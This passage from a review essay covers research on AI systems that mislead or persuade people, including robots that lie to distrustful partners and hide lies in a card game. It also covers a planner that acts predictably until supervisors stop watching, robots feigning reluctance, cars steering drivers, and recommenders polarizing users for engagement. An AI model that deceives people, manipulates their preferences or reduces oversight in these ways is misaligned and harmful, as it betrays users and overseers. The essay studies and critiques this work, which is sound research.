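Here R_m(k) is the task reward at site k, and 1(A_k) equals 1 if the robot's action increases trust and 0 otherwise. In the simulation, the robot earned the bonus whenever its advice matched what was at the site. The bonus is 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and 0.04 at the fifteenth.

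At a site the robot knows to be safe, lying to a person with trust t saves (1 − 2t) × 44 points on average. If we count only the saving at the current site, the bonus outweighs it at the first site unless trust is below 0.16. At the last site the bonus can outweigh only a tiny saving, so the robot goes back to misleading anyone whose trust is below 0.5.

When a partner's trust starts at 0.33, final trust is only 0.35 with the bonus. The robot loses 65 points from the bonus if people do the opposite of what it advises, but gains 46 if they ignore the advice, because the bonus pushes it toward the honest advice it should have given anyway. When trust starts at 0.67, the robot loses only 3 points from the bonus.

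Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, replaced the fading bonus with one that limits the damage to the task. A designer chooses ε, the most task reward they are willing to give up. A function Φ then assigns a number to each state of trust, and after every site the robot receives

γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole mission, all of these terms cancel except the ones for the first and last states. With the Φ that Guo and colleagues chose, which is proportional to α, what remains is a fixed amount plus ε/N for each correct piece of advice over N sites, measured from the start of the mission. The robot's choices can therefore change the total bonus by at most ε, so it never pays to sacrifice more than ε of task reward.

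They tested this at a first site with an estimated danger of 6 percent, again assuming reverse psychology. With ε at 0, the robot's advice flipped at neutral trust. With ε at 30, it was honest with somewhat more people, and at 300, with most. An ε of 300 is a large allowance, since the penalty for meeting a threat without gear is 110. The guarantee protects the task score but doesn't limit how many people the robot may mislead. The planner in Mun and colleagues' merging car protects the task more strictly by treating task performance as a fixed constraint.

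With ε at 300, the new objective also gave higher values to missions that began with low trust. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because a robot can earn more bonus with a distrustful partner. A simpler explanation is that the formula subtracts Φ for the first state, and Φ is larger for someone with more good experiences. The robot can't change that amount, so the subtraction gives it no reason to seek distrust. A cruder bonus that rewarded every rise in trust without penalizing falls would be a problem, because a robot could lose trust on purpose and win it back.

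Both bonuses depend on whether the advice matched the outcome, which can discourage caution. Suppose that meeting a threat without gear took away 1,000 health points instead of 100. Gear would then be worth wearing at a 5 percent chance of a threat. But at a first site with a 6 percent chance, the 2021 bonus would lead the robot to recommend no gear even to a fully trusting partner, because that advice would usually match the outcome. Trust has the same bias against caution when people judge advice by outcomes. In simulations by Bhat and colleagues, trust generally ended up low when the robot and the person both cared far more about health than time, because careful advice often seemed unnecessary afterwards.

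### Paying for reported trust

The 2021 bonus works because the robot can earn it only by being right. If the bonus depended on how much trust the person reported, as a chatbot's reward can depend on users' approval, the robot could earn it in ways other than giving honest advice.

Denial might be another. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a model to people's behaviour in an experiment with delivery robots. A long explanation best repaired low trust, but denial best prevented trust from falling after a failure. A scout that could talk, and earned points for trust ratings, might learn to insist that the threat had left just before the person arrived.

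Agreeing with people also raises trust. When the adviser in the study by Bhat and colleagues learned each student's priorities and adopted them, average trust rose from 0.42 to 0.65, but the team's performance did not improve significantly. Adopting those priorities seems reasonable when the person is the one taking the risk, but an adviser scored on trust would also gain by agreeing when the person was wrong.

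*ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) shows how a reward for trust can encourage lies that nobody will discover. A simulated robot advises a teammate in the card game Cheat. An opponent puts cards face down and says what they are, and the teammate decides whether to call "cheating", which exposes the cards. The robot knows whether the opponent is cheating, but the teammate doesn't know that the robot knows. A teammate with little trust in the robot tends to do the opposite of what it says, and trust changes only after a call.

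If the opponent is cheating, the robot can get a distrustful teammate to call by advising against it. The cards then show that the advice was wrong. If the opponent is honest, the robot can prevent a call by recommending one, and the cards stay face down. Yu and colleagues trained three policies on records of 8,000 simulated games and counted how often each lie worked:

| Reward | Lies that the cards exposed | Lies that stayed hidden | Correct decisions at low trust |
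|---|---|---|---|
| Team's result | 3,484 | 454 | 73% |
| Team's result plus trust | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% |
| Team's result, plus trust only when trust is low | 192 | 1,468 | 42% |

The last row is ToP-ToM, named after theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe and want. The trust term cut the number of successful lies by more than half, but more than tripled the number that stayed hidden. Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and performance. The benefit to the teammate is doubtful, because the remaining lies are mostly ones they can't detect. When trust was low, the teammate also made worse decisions with ToP-ToM than with random advice, which led to the right decision 53 percent of the time.

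### Predictable first, efficient later

A robot with a distrustful partner could try to earn trust without lying. Srinivasan and Thomason found that giving supporting reasons for an AI system's answer helped when users' trust was low. A robot could also try behaving as people expect, which Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) call explicable behaviour in *Trust-Aware Planning*. They built a planner that chooses when such behaviour is worth the loss in efficiency.

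The robot has a more accurate map than its supervisor, so its best route may look like a mistake. It can take that route or a less efficient one that makes sense on the supervisor's map. It could also explain the difference, though that takes extra communication. Taking a route the supervisor expects raises trust by one level. A surprising route can lower trust if the supervisor sees it, but raises trust if the supervisor isn't watching and the robot reaches its goal. Supervisors watch less as their trust grows.

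In a simulated Mars mission with four levels of trust, the best policy was to act explicably at the three lowest levels and efficiently at the highest. Its expected cost when starting from the lowest level was 179, compared with 416 for always acting explicably.

Zahedi and colleagues then recruited 79 people to supervise a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. The trust-aware robot acted explicably at the lower two trust levels and efficiently at the upper two. By the last round, average trust in it was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose between the two routes at random and 0.39 for one that always took the efficient route. Its total cost, including the supervisors' time, was significantly lower than the always explicable robot's. The analysis left out people who had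 watched in three rounds or fewer, so it provides little evidence about supervisors who trust a robot from the start.

This robot earns trust by doing its job in a way people understand, which is clearly better than giving bad advice. But the planner still gains by reducing oversight. The estimated chance that a participant would watch, based on data from the other three groups, fell from 72 percent at the lowest level of trust to 23 percent at the highest. The robot takes the expected route until the supervisor has learned to expect it and is less likely to watch, and then it stops taking that route.

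Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's map is correct, so nothing goes wrong in this model. They acknowledge that a real robot could be mistaken and suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the planner doesn't build complete trust when it isn't warranted.

### Closing the door

Predictable routes may not reassure someone who suspects a robot's motives. *Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments* (Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan, 2026) describes a cleaning robot in a house with a safe full of valuables. The owner doesn't know the robot's goal and would have no reason to believe its assurances.

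One option is for the robot to make a preemptive commitment that leaves it unable to do what the owner fears, for example by locking the door to the room with the safe. For each position, the planner computes how well an imaginary robot could still do if its only goal were to break the owner's rules. It then penalizes the real robot until that value reaches zero. This works only if the robot can take an irreversible step, which was not possible in two of the four test environments.

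The other option is legible avoidance, in which the robot visibly keeps away from the valuables. At each step the planner favours the action that would be least useful to the imaginary rule-breaker, while still requiring a minimum level of performance on the real task. Computing this took 0.1 to 24 seconds, compared with less than 0.05 seconds for a commitment.

Thirty people watched simulated robots use these two strategies and an ordinary efficient route. They had to protect a valuable item and could stop a robot they thought might damage it:

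| | Efficient route | Preemptive commitment | Legible avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall trust (1–7) | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| Suspected intent to damage the item (1–7) | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| People who stopped the robot | 13% | 27% | 7% |

Overall trust did not differ significantly between the robots, but people suspected the avoiding robot of harmful intent significantly less than either of the others. The committing robot did worse than its designers had hoped, probably because it had to move toward the valuable item before it could shut itself out. The stopping rates are only suggestive, since 27 percent is only eight people.

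Still, people were most reassured when the robot kept its distance, although this strategy guaranteed least. The robot could turn back later, which it could not do if it had locked itself out. A designer who chose between the two strategies by asking people how much they trusted each robot would probably choose the robot that keeps its distance.

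## Robots that mislead or persuade their partners

The scouting robot deceived people whose goals it shared. A robot may also have different goals from its partner, who then has to guess them from its actions. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, by Dylan Losey and Dorsa Sadigh, opens with a person sending a robot to the kitchen for two plates. The robot brings back only one, though it could easily have carried both. The person concludes that carrying plates is hard for the robot and fetches the other.

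### The plate-carrying game

Losey and Sadigh's formal version has two rounds. In each round, the robot or the person can carry up to two plates to the table, but they can't both carry at once. At the end, each earns a point for every plate on the table. A player who carries u plates in a round loses θ × u² points, where θ is the weight that player gives to effort. The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25.

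Carrying one plate in a round takes θ points off a player's score, and carrying a second takes off another 3θ. A player working alone therefore carries two plates a round if θ is below 1/3, one if θ is between 1/3 and 1, and none if it is higher. Both players here would carry two if they had to work alone. Losey and Sadigh assume that when the person knows the robot's θ, the robot carries all four plates. It then earns 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4 points, and the person earns 4 without carrying any.

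Now suppose the person doesn't know the robot's θ and thinks it equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.5. A trusting person, as the paper defines one, assumes the robot acts as it would if its θ were common knowledge. The robot brings one plate in the first round. A straightforward robot would do that only if its θ were between 1/3 and 1, so the person's estimate becomes 2/3, more than three times the true value. In the second round, the person carries two plates and the robot none. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 points and the person earns 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 2. Feigning reluctance raises the robot's score by 0.4 points and lowers the person's by 2.

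The robot's planner solves an ordinary MDP whose state includes the person's belief about θ, much as the state for the table-clearing arm included trust. The robot misleads the person, though nobody programmed it to, because bringing one plate changes that belief in a way that saves work later.

The plan can fail, however, because after the first round the person could do nothing, let the robot bring one more plate, and finish with the same 2 points as by carrying. Losey and Sadigh assume that the two players settle on the same arrangement, here the one in which the person carries, and acknowledge that this won't always happen.

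### A partner who suspects the robot

A more suspicious person knows that a robot might bring one plate to get out of work, and can calculate which robots would. Feigning reluctance earns the robot 3 − θ and carrying everything earns it 4 − 8θ, so any robot with a θ above 1/7 does better by feigning. This person can therefore infer from one plate only that θ is between 1/7 and 1, with an average of 4/7.

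Whether that is enough to get them out of their chair depends on their prior, the probabilities they gave to different values of θ beforehand. Losey and Sadigh compare the uniform prior with a Boltzmann one, which falls off exponentially and makes low values much more likely:

| The person | Plates carried by robot | Plates carried by person | Robot's reward | Person's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
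| Knows the robot's θ | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Is trusting, with either prior | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Is suspicious, with the uniform prior | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Is suspicious, with the Boltzmann prior | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |

Under the uniform prior, seven in nine of the robots that bring one plate really are reluctant, with a θ above 1/3. The suspicious person knows that the other two in nine are pretending, but still gets up and carries two plates. The robot with a θ of 0.2 benefits from the honest robots that also bring one plate.

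Under the Boltzmann prior, about 96 percent of robots have a θ below 1/3. If every robot that stood to gain brought one plate, only about 15 percent of those robots would be truly reluctant. So the suspicious person stays seated, and the robot, which can predict this, carries everything. But a trusting person with the same prior is still fooled, because on seeing a single plate they rule out every θ below 1/3, however likely they thought those values were before.

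Economists have studied how far someone can steer a partner who reasons correctly. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge knows that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, and reports the results truthfully. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, knowing that half of those convicted are innocent.

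The prosecutor can't do better because, when people update their beliefs correctly, the average of their updated beliefs, weighted by how often each one comes up, has to equal the belief they started with. The same constraint applies to the robot's audience, even though the prosecutor commits to an investigation in advance and the robot doesn't. In the plate game with the uniform prior, the average θ is 0.75, and a suspicious person's estimates also average 0.75 over all the robots they might meet. A trusting person's estimates average 0.81, so on average they come to think robots are lazier than they are.

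Being right on average does not always protect a person from a particular robot. With the uniform prior, the suspicious person gets the same 2 points as the trusting one and is just as wrong to carry plates for this robot. To do better, the suspicious person would need to know more about robots in general or about this one.

### Pulling the table the wrong way

Misleading someone doesn't always leave them worse off. In a simulation by Losey and Sadigh, a person and a robot push a table toward a goal. Both want it to end up close to the goal, and both dislike effort, the robot about five times as much as the person. At first, the simulated person believes the robot hardly minds effort, so they leave most of the pushing to it. After each move, the person adjusts this estimate to reduce the gap between the push they predicted from the robot and the one they saw.

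A robot that plans over this learning process begins by pulling the table away from the goal. The person quickly raises their estimate of how much the robot dislikes effort, and takes over. The robot exerts more total effort than it would under two simpler strategies, but the table ends up closer to the goal, and both the robot and the person do better overall.

Losey and Sadigh describe the pull as misleading. But the person's first estimate was about fifty times too low, so at least some of what they learned from the pull was true. That is probably a large part of why they gained from it. The person in the plate game, by contrast, started with a reasonable estimate and ended with a worse one.

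The robot's advantage also depends on the person learning as expected. When simulated people never changed their estimate, the robot wasted effort on the pull and could do worse than under the simpler strategies. Losey and Sadigh recommend that the robot assume its partner learns fast when it is unclear how the partner learns, because the planner then makes fewer misleading moves.

### Unbalancing the pendulum

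The researchers tried the idea on ten volunteers, who used a keyboard to balance a simulated pendulum on a moving cart. A virtual robot could push the cart too. In five trials the robot always helped, and in the other five it began by pushing the wrong way and unbalancing the pendulum. The researchers wrote this behaviour by hand, basing it on their model. The robot's objective was to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person more involved.

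With the unbalancing robot, people spent significantly more of the time controlling the cart, and the pendulum spent significantly less time upright. On a 7-point scale, agreement that the robot shared their goal of keeping the pendulum up fell from 5.60 to 3.45. Yet people felt they understood the two robots about equally well (5.45 and 5.05). They were partly right that the unbalancing robot had a different objective, because its objective also included making them work.

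Losey and Sadigh suggest that such behaviour could be useful in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much leaves patients with too little to do. The aim is good, since rehabilitation depends on the patient's effort. But the experiment doesn't show that the false belief contributed anything, because people have to correct a tilting pendulum whatever they think the robot wants. The study also didn't test a robot that simply helped less, or one that warned people before making the task harder.

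A patient could agree to either of those in advance, just as people agree to lift heavier weights. Deception would need a defence only if patients tried harder when they believed the machine didn't care about the result, and an experiment in which ten people balanced a pendulum can't show whether they do.

### Persuasion as a design choice

The influence in the plate game came from a planner, but in the field of persuasive robotics, researchers design it themselves. They give a robot a particular voice, phrase or role and measure whether people do what it asks.

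In an early experiment, Siegel, Breazeal and Norton (2009), in *Persuasive Robotics*, had a humanoid robot ask visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston to donate to the MIT lab that had built it. Each visitor had received five one-dollar bills for taking part. Before asking for donations, the robot explained how it worked and argued that the uneven distribution of technology was a serious problem. The researchers gave it either a man's or a woman's recorded voice and otherwise changed only a few words of the script. Men gave more often to the robot with the woman's voice, and women showed little preference.

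Siegel's *Persuasive Robotics* (2009), the master's thesis behind that paper, reports that 49 of the 87 visitors were men, and that the men gave an average of $2.78 to the female-voiced robot and $1.96 to the male-voiced one. That difference was not statistically significant, but the difference in how many men gave anything was (p < .027). Siegel measured seven outcomes in each of four experiments, then split the results by the visitors' sex and by whether they had come alone. With so many comparisons, a few results at this level would turn up by chance.

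Another of Siegel's experiments tested whether a robot is less persuasive when people know that a person is controlling it. The team told some visitors that the robot was not autonomous and drew back a curtain to show them the operator. Siegel expected this to reduce donations. Among the 82 visitors, those who saw the operator gave more, although the difference fell just short of significance (p < .059). They may have felt that they were giving to a person.

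### A cat that scolds

*The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014) describes four studies in which people chose settings on a simulated washing machine. In some conditions, the iCat, a small robot with a cat's face, judged each choice with words such as "fantastic" or "awful". In the first study, with 33 people, those who got the robot's feedback saved more energy than those who only saw how many kilowatt-hours they had used. The robot's criticism changed behaviour more than its praise did.

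The same thing happened when each person received only praise or only criticism. A third study, with 120 people, found that criticism worked better when similar washing tasks followed one another, presumably because people could apply what they had just learned. In the fourth study, with 73 students, Midden and Ham scored how much each comment changed the energy use of a student's next choice. Criticism lowered the score by 0.16 and praise by 0.05. When the students also had to get the clothes clean, praise became even less effective, but criticism kept its effect.

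Whether the cat's face mattered is less clear. In the second study, the cat did better than a screen that turned red and buzzed. But in an experiment with 76 people in *Social influence of a persuasive agent*, judgements of good or bad performance saved more energy than plain figures, whether an embodied agent or a computer gave them. In earlier work that Midden and Ham cite, adding an energy meter to the controls cut consumption by 18 percent.

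The cat's comments were true because it criticized people only for choices that used a lot of energy. A cat rewarded for saving energy would have less incentive to be fair. Given these results, it could learn to criticize economical washes too, at least until people noticed that it criticized every choice.

### Which techniques hold up

Criticism from robots has persuaded people consistently, but mostly in one laboratory's studies, which used the same robotic cat and simulated washing machine. Other techniques have done less well when retested. In *It Would Make Me Happy if You Used My Guess*, Saunderson and Nejat (2019) had pairs of robots compete to influence 200 people who were guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar. Of the ten strategies tested, the emotional and logical ones looked most promising. The logical strategy's promise did not carry over to the follow-up, *Investigating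 Strategies for Robot Persuasion in Social Human–Robot Interaction* (2022), where the emotional appeal was significantly more persuasive than both the logical appeal and a neutral robot.

In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority*, the same researchers, Saunderson and Nejat (2021), found that a robot was more persuasive as a helper than when it was in charge. They had expected the opposite, as research on people would suggest. According to University of Toronto Engineering's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, 32 volunteers did memory and attention tasks with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper was the experimenter for some of them and a human experimenter's assistant for the others. People changed their answers to match Pepper's suggestions more often when it was the assistant, and more often when it offered money for correct answers than when it threatened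 to take money away for wrong ones.

Punishment persuaded less than reward in the Toronto study, while criticism persuaded more than praise in the washing machine study. These findings are compatible because a fine is a threat, while "awful" is mostly information about the last wash. But a designer who had read only one of the studies could easily draw the wrong lesson for a new robot.

*A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos, 2022), which covers 60 experiments, suggests that this problem is general. More than half of the experiments had fewer than 20 participants, and 87 percent took place in a laboratory, usually with a hidden person controlling the robot. Only two of the field studies were long-term, lasting six weeks and six months. A robot's physical presence generally made it more persuasive than a leaflet or a desktop computer,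 but comparisons with virtual characters and human persuaders gave mixed results. Experiments on the robot's character, such as how humanlike it seemed, also gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues note that few researchers have repeated the experiments that combine several techniques.

Designers are building persuasive robots without waiting for firmer evidence. *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of robots that encourage people to exercise, eat better or take their medicine, 30 of them published since 2019. Much of this encouragement is open coaching, with robots giving feedback on performance in 23 studies and instructions in 19. But the review also lists social techniques such as reciprocity, in which the robot uses people's tendency to return favours. Doing people favours to make them feel indebted needs more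 justification, even if they end up fitter, than counting their squats, which helps them do what they set out to do.

These robots mostly follow scripts, so they keep using a technique even when it fails. A robot that learned from each user's responses could find out what works on that person, even if it works on nobody else. Language models make this easier because they can compose new arguments during a conversation. Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) piloted a way to study persuasion by robots that use such models, including the communication strategies the robots adopt.

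### Cars that plan over other drivers

A car can influence people without saying anything. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh and colleagues (2016) built a planner that predicts how a nearby driver will respond to whatever the car does. The car chooses its plan u_R to maximize

R_R( u_R, u_H*(u_R) )

where R_R is the car's reward and u_H*(u_R) is the driver's best response to that plan, according to a model of what drivers want. A planner that treats the other car as a moving obstacle waits for a gap before it merges. This one can see that if it starts to move over, the other driver will brake and make a gap. At an intersection, it may even back up a little so that the human driver goes first.

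The car's reward depends on how the human driver responds, so the planner has an incentive to control that response. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) uses the same kind of planning to rearrange traffic so that more vehicles fit on the road, and acknowledges that optimizing the car's reward "can implicitly *manipulate*" what human drivers do.

In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car first tests how fast the driver behind it wants to go. A passive car can't find this out, because it assumes the driver wants to go only as fast as the car does. If the driver is in a hurry, the car heads for the widest gap in the next lane and then slows down to block the driver, who changes lanes. Like the table-clearing robot reaching for the can, the car learns what kind of person it is dealing with and then acts on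 the result.

*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) warns that planning of this kind is making cars more aggressive, and proposes adding courtesy toward other drivers to the car's objective. Courtesy also helps explain recordings of real traffic, in which people seem to accept some inconvenience to spare others.

### When drivers learn

The planner built by Sadigh and colleagues assumes that drivers respond to a given move the same way every time. But drivers who have braked for the same car several times may speed up to stop it cutting in. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, found that this kind of planning loses its influence as people learn to anticipate the robot. Their results suggested making the robot's actions harder to anticipate as a remedy.

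*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that plans for how a person will adapt to it. The robot can see where everyone is, but it has to infer the person's strategy and how that strategy changes in response to the robot's behaviour. It assigns probabilities to several possible models of the person and updates them during the interaction. It then chooses actions based on how it expects them to affect the person's next move and future strategy.

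Sagheb and colleagues tested this with 11 people who interacted with a drone and 20 who drove a simulated car beside an autonomous one. Over more than 25 interactions, the new planner and a simplified version of it kept their influence better than earlier methods, which worked for the first few encounters until people adapted. The samples are small, but the decline of the earlier methods is to be expected, since someone who set the table with the same robot every evening would soon stop trusting it too.

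A longer horizon gives the car a reason to avoid provoking drivers, since a driver it cuts off today may block it tomorrow. But it also gives the car a reason to keep drivers from learning how it behaves, because it has less influence over drivers who can predict it.

Sagheb and colleagues argue that people and robots often need to influence each other to work together smoothly. This is hard to dispute on the road, where a car that never affected other drivers might never merge. Much of this influence is also honest. When a car edges into a lane because it is about to merge, the other driver yields because they correctly believe it will merge.

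But this defence doesn't cover everything the planners do. A rehabilitation patient can discuss the treatment with a therapist, whereas the driver whom the simulated car blocks has their own destination and never agreed to take part. The car's objective includes that driver's interests only if a designer adds them. Deliberate unpredictability is even harder to justify, because drivers avoid collisions by predicting what the cars around them will do.

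## Simulated recommenders that change users' preferences

Many people open the same video or news app several times a day for years, so its recommender has many chances to change what they like and plenty of time to benefit from the change. Platforms increasingly train recommenders to maximize long-term engagement, usually with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time.

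Such a recommender can gain from changing people's tastes because it does better with some tastes than with others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that a platform may have more content for some tastes, and that people with strong preferences may engage more than people with mild ones. A platform with hundreds of new football videos a day and two about beekeeping would do better if its beekeeping viewers came to prefer football. The recommender also gains when users become more predictable, because it wastes fewer suggestions.

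### Polarizing users to please them later

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) call it "user tampering" when a recommender changes people's opinions or preferences to get more engagement from them later. They first described it in a 2021 preprint.

Their causal model is motivated by an example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records of them, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The model therefore needs a variable for interests that the recommender can't see. What people read can change those interests, so the model contains the path used in the graphical test for influence incentives, which runs from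 the recommendation through the user's interests to later clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the recommender can raise its expected reward by changing users' preferences. A trained recommender "exploits" it if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation than it would have made after the same training with users whose preferences it couldn't affect. This definition doesn't require harm. A music app that plays simple jazz to a beginner so that they will enjoy harder jazz later would also be exploiting user tampering.

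Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political feed to see whether a standard algorithm would learn to do this. The feed shows each user 30 posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and the recommender earns 1 point per click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 percent chance of clicking on any other. Each right-wing post they see multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing posts by a random factor that is above 1 on average, up to a ceiling of 75 percent. Left-wing posts have the same effect on right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which seeing opposing views made some social media users more polarized, but they describe it as greatly simplified.

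Suppose the factor is always 1.1 (an invented value) and the recommender can identify which user it has. Thirty left-wing posts would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing posts followed by 23 left-wing ones would get 0.7 + 17.25, or about 18. The first right-wing post gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing post would, so a myopic recommender would never show it. But it adds 0.04 to the expected clicks on every left-wing post that follows, which makes up for the loss after eight of them.

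The simulated recommender had to learn all this using only data on how many posts it had shown from each source and how many of them the user had clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They chose the basic version because it provably converges on the best policy, whereas the neural-network version common in industry might have settled on a harmless policy that was good but not the best.

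With left-wing users, the recommender spent most of the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing posts and identifying the users' politics. In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing posts, although few users clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing posts for the second half. It followed the same pattern for right-wing users, with left and right swapped. The same three phases appeared with users who were not in its training data.

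Centrist users mostly got centrist posts. Nothing in this simulation could polarize them, so they serve as a partial control. The recommender showed people content they disliked only when doing so would change their preferences.

A much simpler policy, which picked sources at random for the first ten posts and then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the tampering policy when a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But the simple policy also causes some polarization, since about three of its ten random posts come from the side the user opposes. A recommender that never showed partisans posts from the other side would have made a cleaner comparison.

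The experiment shows that an ordinary algorithm will find and use a way to change its users if one exists. It can't show how often such ways exist, because the researchers built this one into the simulation. An operator could also pursue such changes on purpose. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) describes a similar simulation in which one agent was rewarded for moving users' political beliefs toward polarization and another for moving them away from it.

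### Why fixes for reward tampering don't carry over

AI safety researchers had already worked on a similar-sounding problem called reward tampering, in which a system interferes with its own estimate of what it should be rewarded for. For example, a cleaning robot that learns from its owner what "clean" means might corrupt its record of the owner's instructions until a dirty floor counts as clean. The right answer is still what the owner wanted, and nothing the robot does can change that.

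A recommender's reward is a fixed rule, such as 1 point per click. Tampering changes the user, who is part of the recommender's environment, but not the rule. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that three of the proposed fixes for reward tampering fail for this reason. All three assume that what the system observes doesn't depend on the hidden quantity it is trying to learn. But a recommender has to observe clicks to learn anything, and clicks depend on the user's interests.

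Another fix does not need this assumption. The designer models the user's preferences at the start and rewards the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts, whatever the user really does. Kasirzadeh and Evans accept that this could work in theory, but object that the model would go out of date. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep seeing few political articles. So the fix carries over, but it makes the recommender less useful, and reducing that loss would require knowing how the person's interests would have developed without the tampering.

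Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest building recommenders from several parts and using reinforcement learning only in the parts that represent interests other than the user's, such as those of content creators. This may only move the problem to those parts. If creators benefit from clicks, a part that plans ahead on their behalf can also gain by changing what users want to click on.

### Forecasting how tastes would move

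Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose that a company should estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before deploying it, and then train it to avoid changes that look suspect.

They represent a user's preferences as a vector u and each item as a vector x. An item's value to the user is the product u·x. In their experiments, both vectors are points on a circle, so the value is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the item points the same way as the user's taste, 0 at a right angle and −1 in the opposite direction.

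A company sees feeds and choices but never sees u. To get from one to the other, Carroll and colleagues assume a choice model:

chance of choosing x ∝ (share of x in the feed) × e^(β u·x)

The number β sets how consistently people pick what they like. At β = 0 they choose at random.

A neural network takes a user's past feeds and choices as input and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model turns that into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match users' actual choices. A simulation then forecasts the effect of a new recommender. In each round, the recommender proposes a feed, the network simulates a choice from it, and both are added to the user's record. Averaging many runs gives an estimate of how preferences would change. Because existing users have already spent time with an old recommender,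 additional networks estimate their initial preferences and how those would have developed under a different system.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. They adapted a theory from economics in which people drift toward preferences that are convenient to have. For example, someone who moves to a town with one jazz club might come to like jazz. The simulated users expected future feeds to look like the most common items in the current one, and their preferences drifted toward what such feeds would satisfy.

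The network learned from 7,500 records of ten choices each to predict preferences about as well as an exact calculation that used the users' true rules. It still did so when the assumed choice model was somewhat wrong, but larger errors in that model made the predictions worse.

### Safe shifts

Predicting how users' preferences would change doesn't establish whether the change is desirable. Carroll and colleagues list a few "safe shifts" that they trust not to be especially harmful and penalize a recommender for departing from them, so they don't have to define good and bad changes.

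The two safe shifts are no change from the user's initial preferences and the change that would have happened with a recommender that picks content at random. Ideally, the comparison would be with someone who could survey all the content and decide freely what to care about. A random feed is a practical substitute, since nobody is steering it.

The penalty is the gap between how much people enjoy their choices with the preferences they now have and how much they would have enjoyed the same choices with the safe ones. With the weights that Carroll and colleagues used, the new objective comes to the following sum for each choice x:

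x·u(now) + x·u(initial) + x·u(random feed)

An item that would please all three versions of the user can earn up to 3 points. An item that pleases only the version shaped by the recommender earns at most 1, and less if the other versions would have disliked it.

In the experiment, users' preferences began around 130° on the circle. The researchers made users' choices more predictable near two points, with β = 1 at 80° and β = 4 at 270°. Even a feed with equal amounts of everything would produce an average value of 0.45 per choice from a user at 80° and 0.86 from one at 270°, so a recommender could gain by moving users to 270°. With the random feed, most users drifted toward 80°.

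These are the total scores per user, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs:

| Users' choices, judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Random-feed preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

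Training the recommender for the long run raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49, but judged by their original preferences, users would have got nothing out of what they ended up choosing. Their preferences had moved to 270°, which is 140° from where they started, so they now liked content they had originally disliked.

The myopic recommender had no incentive to change anyone, yet as a side effect it also pushed people toward 270°, though less strongly.

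With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender kept people close to the safe shifts. Engagement fell 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below that of the ordinary myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though few companies would agree. The sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum, so the increase shows only that the training worked. Whether users are better off depends on whether the three terms are a good measure of their interests.

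### What the forecasts missed

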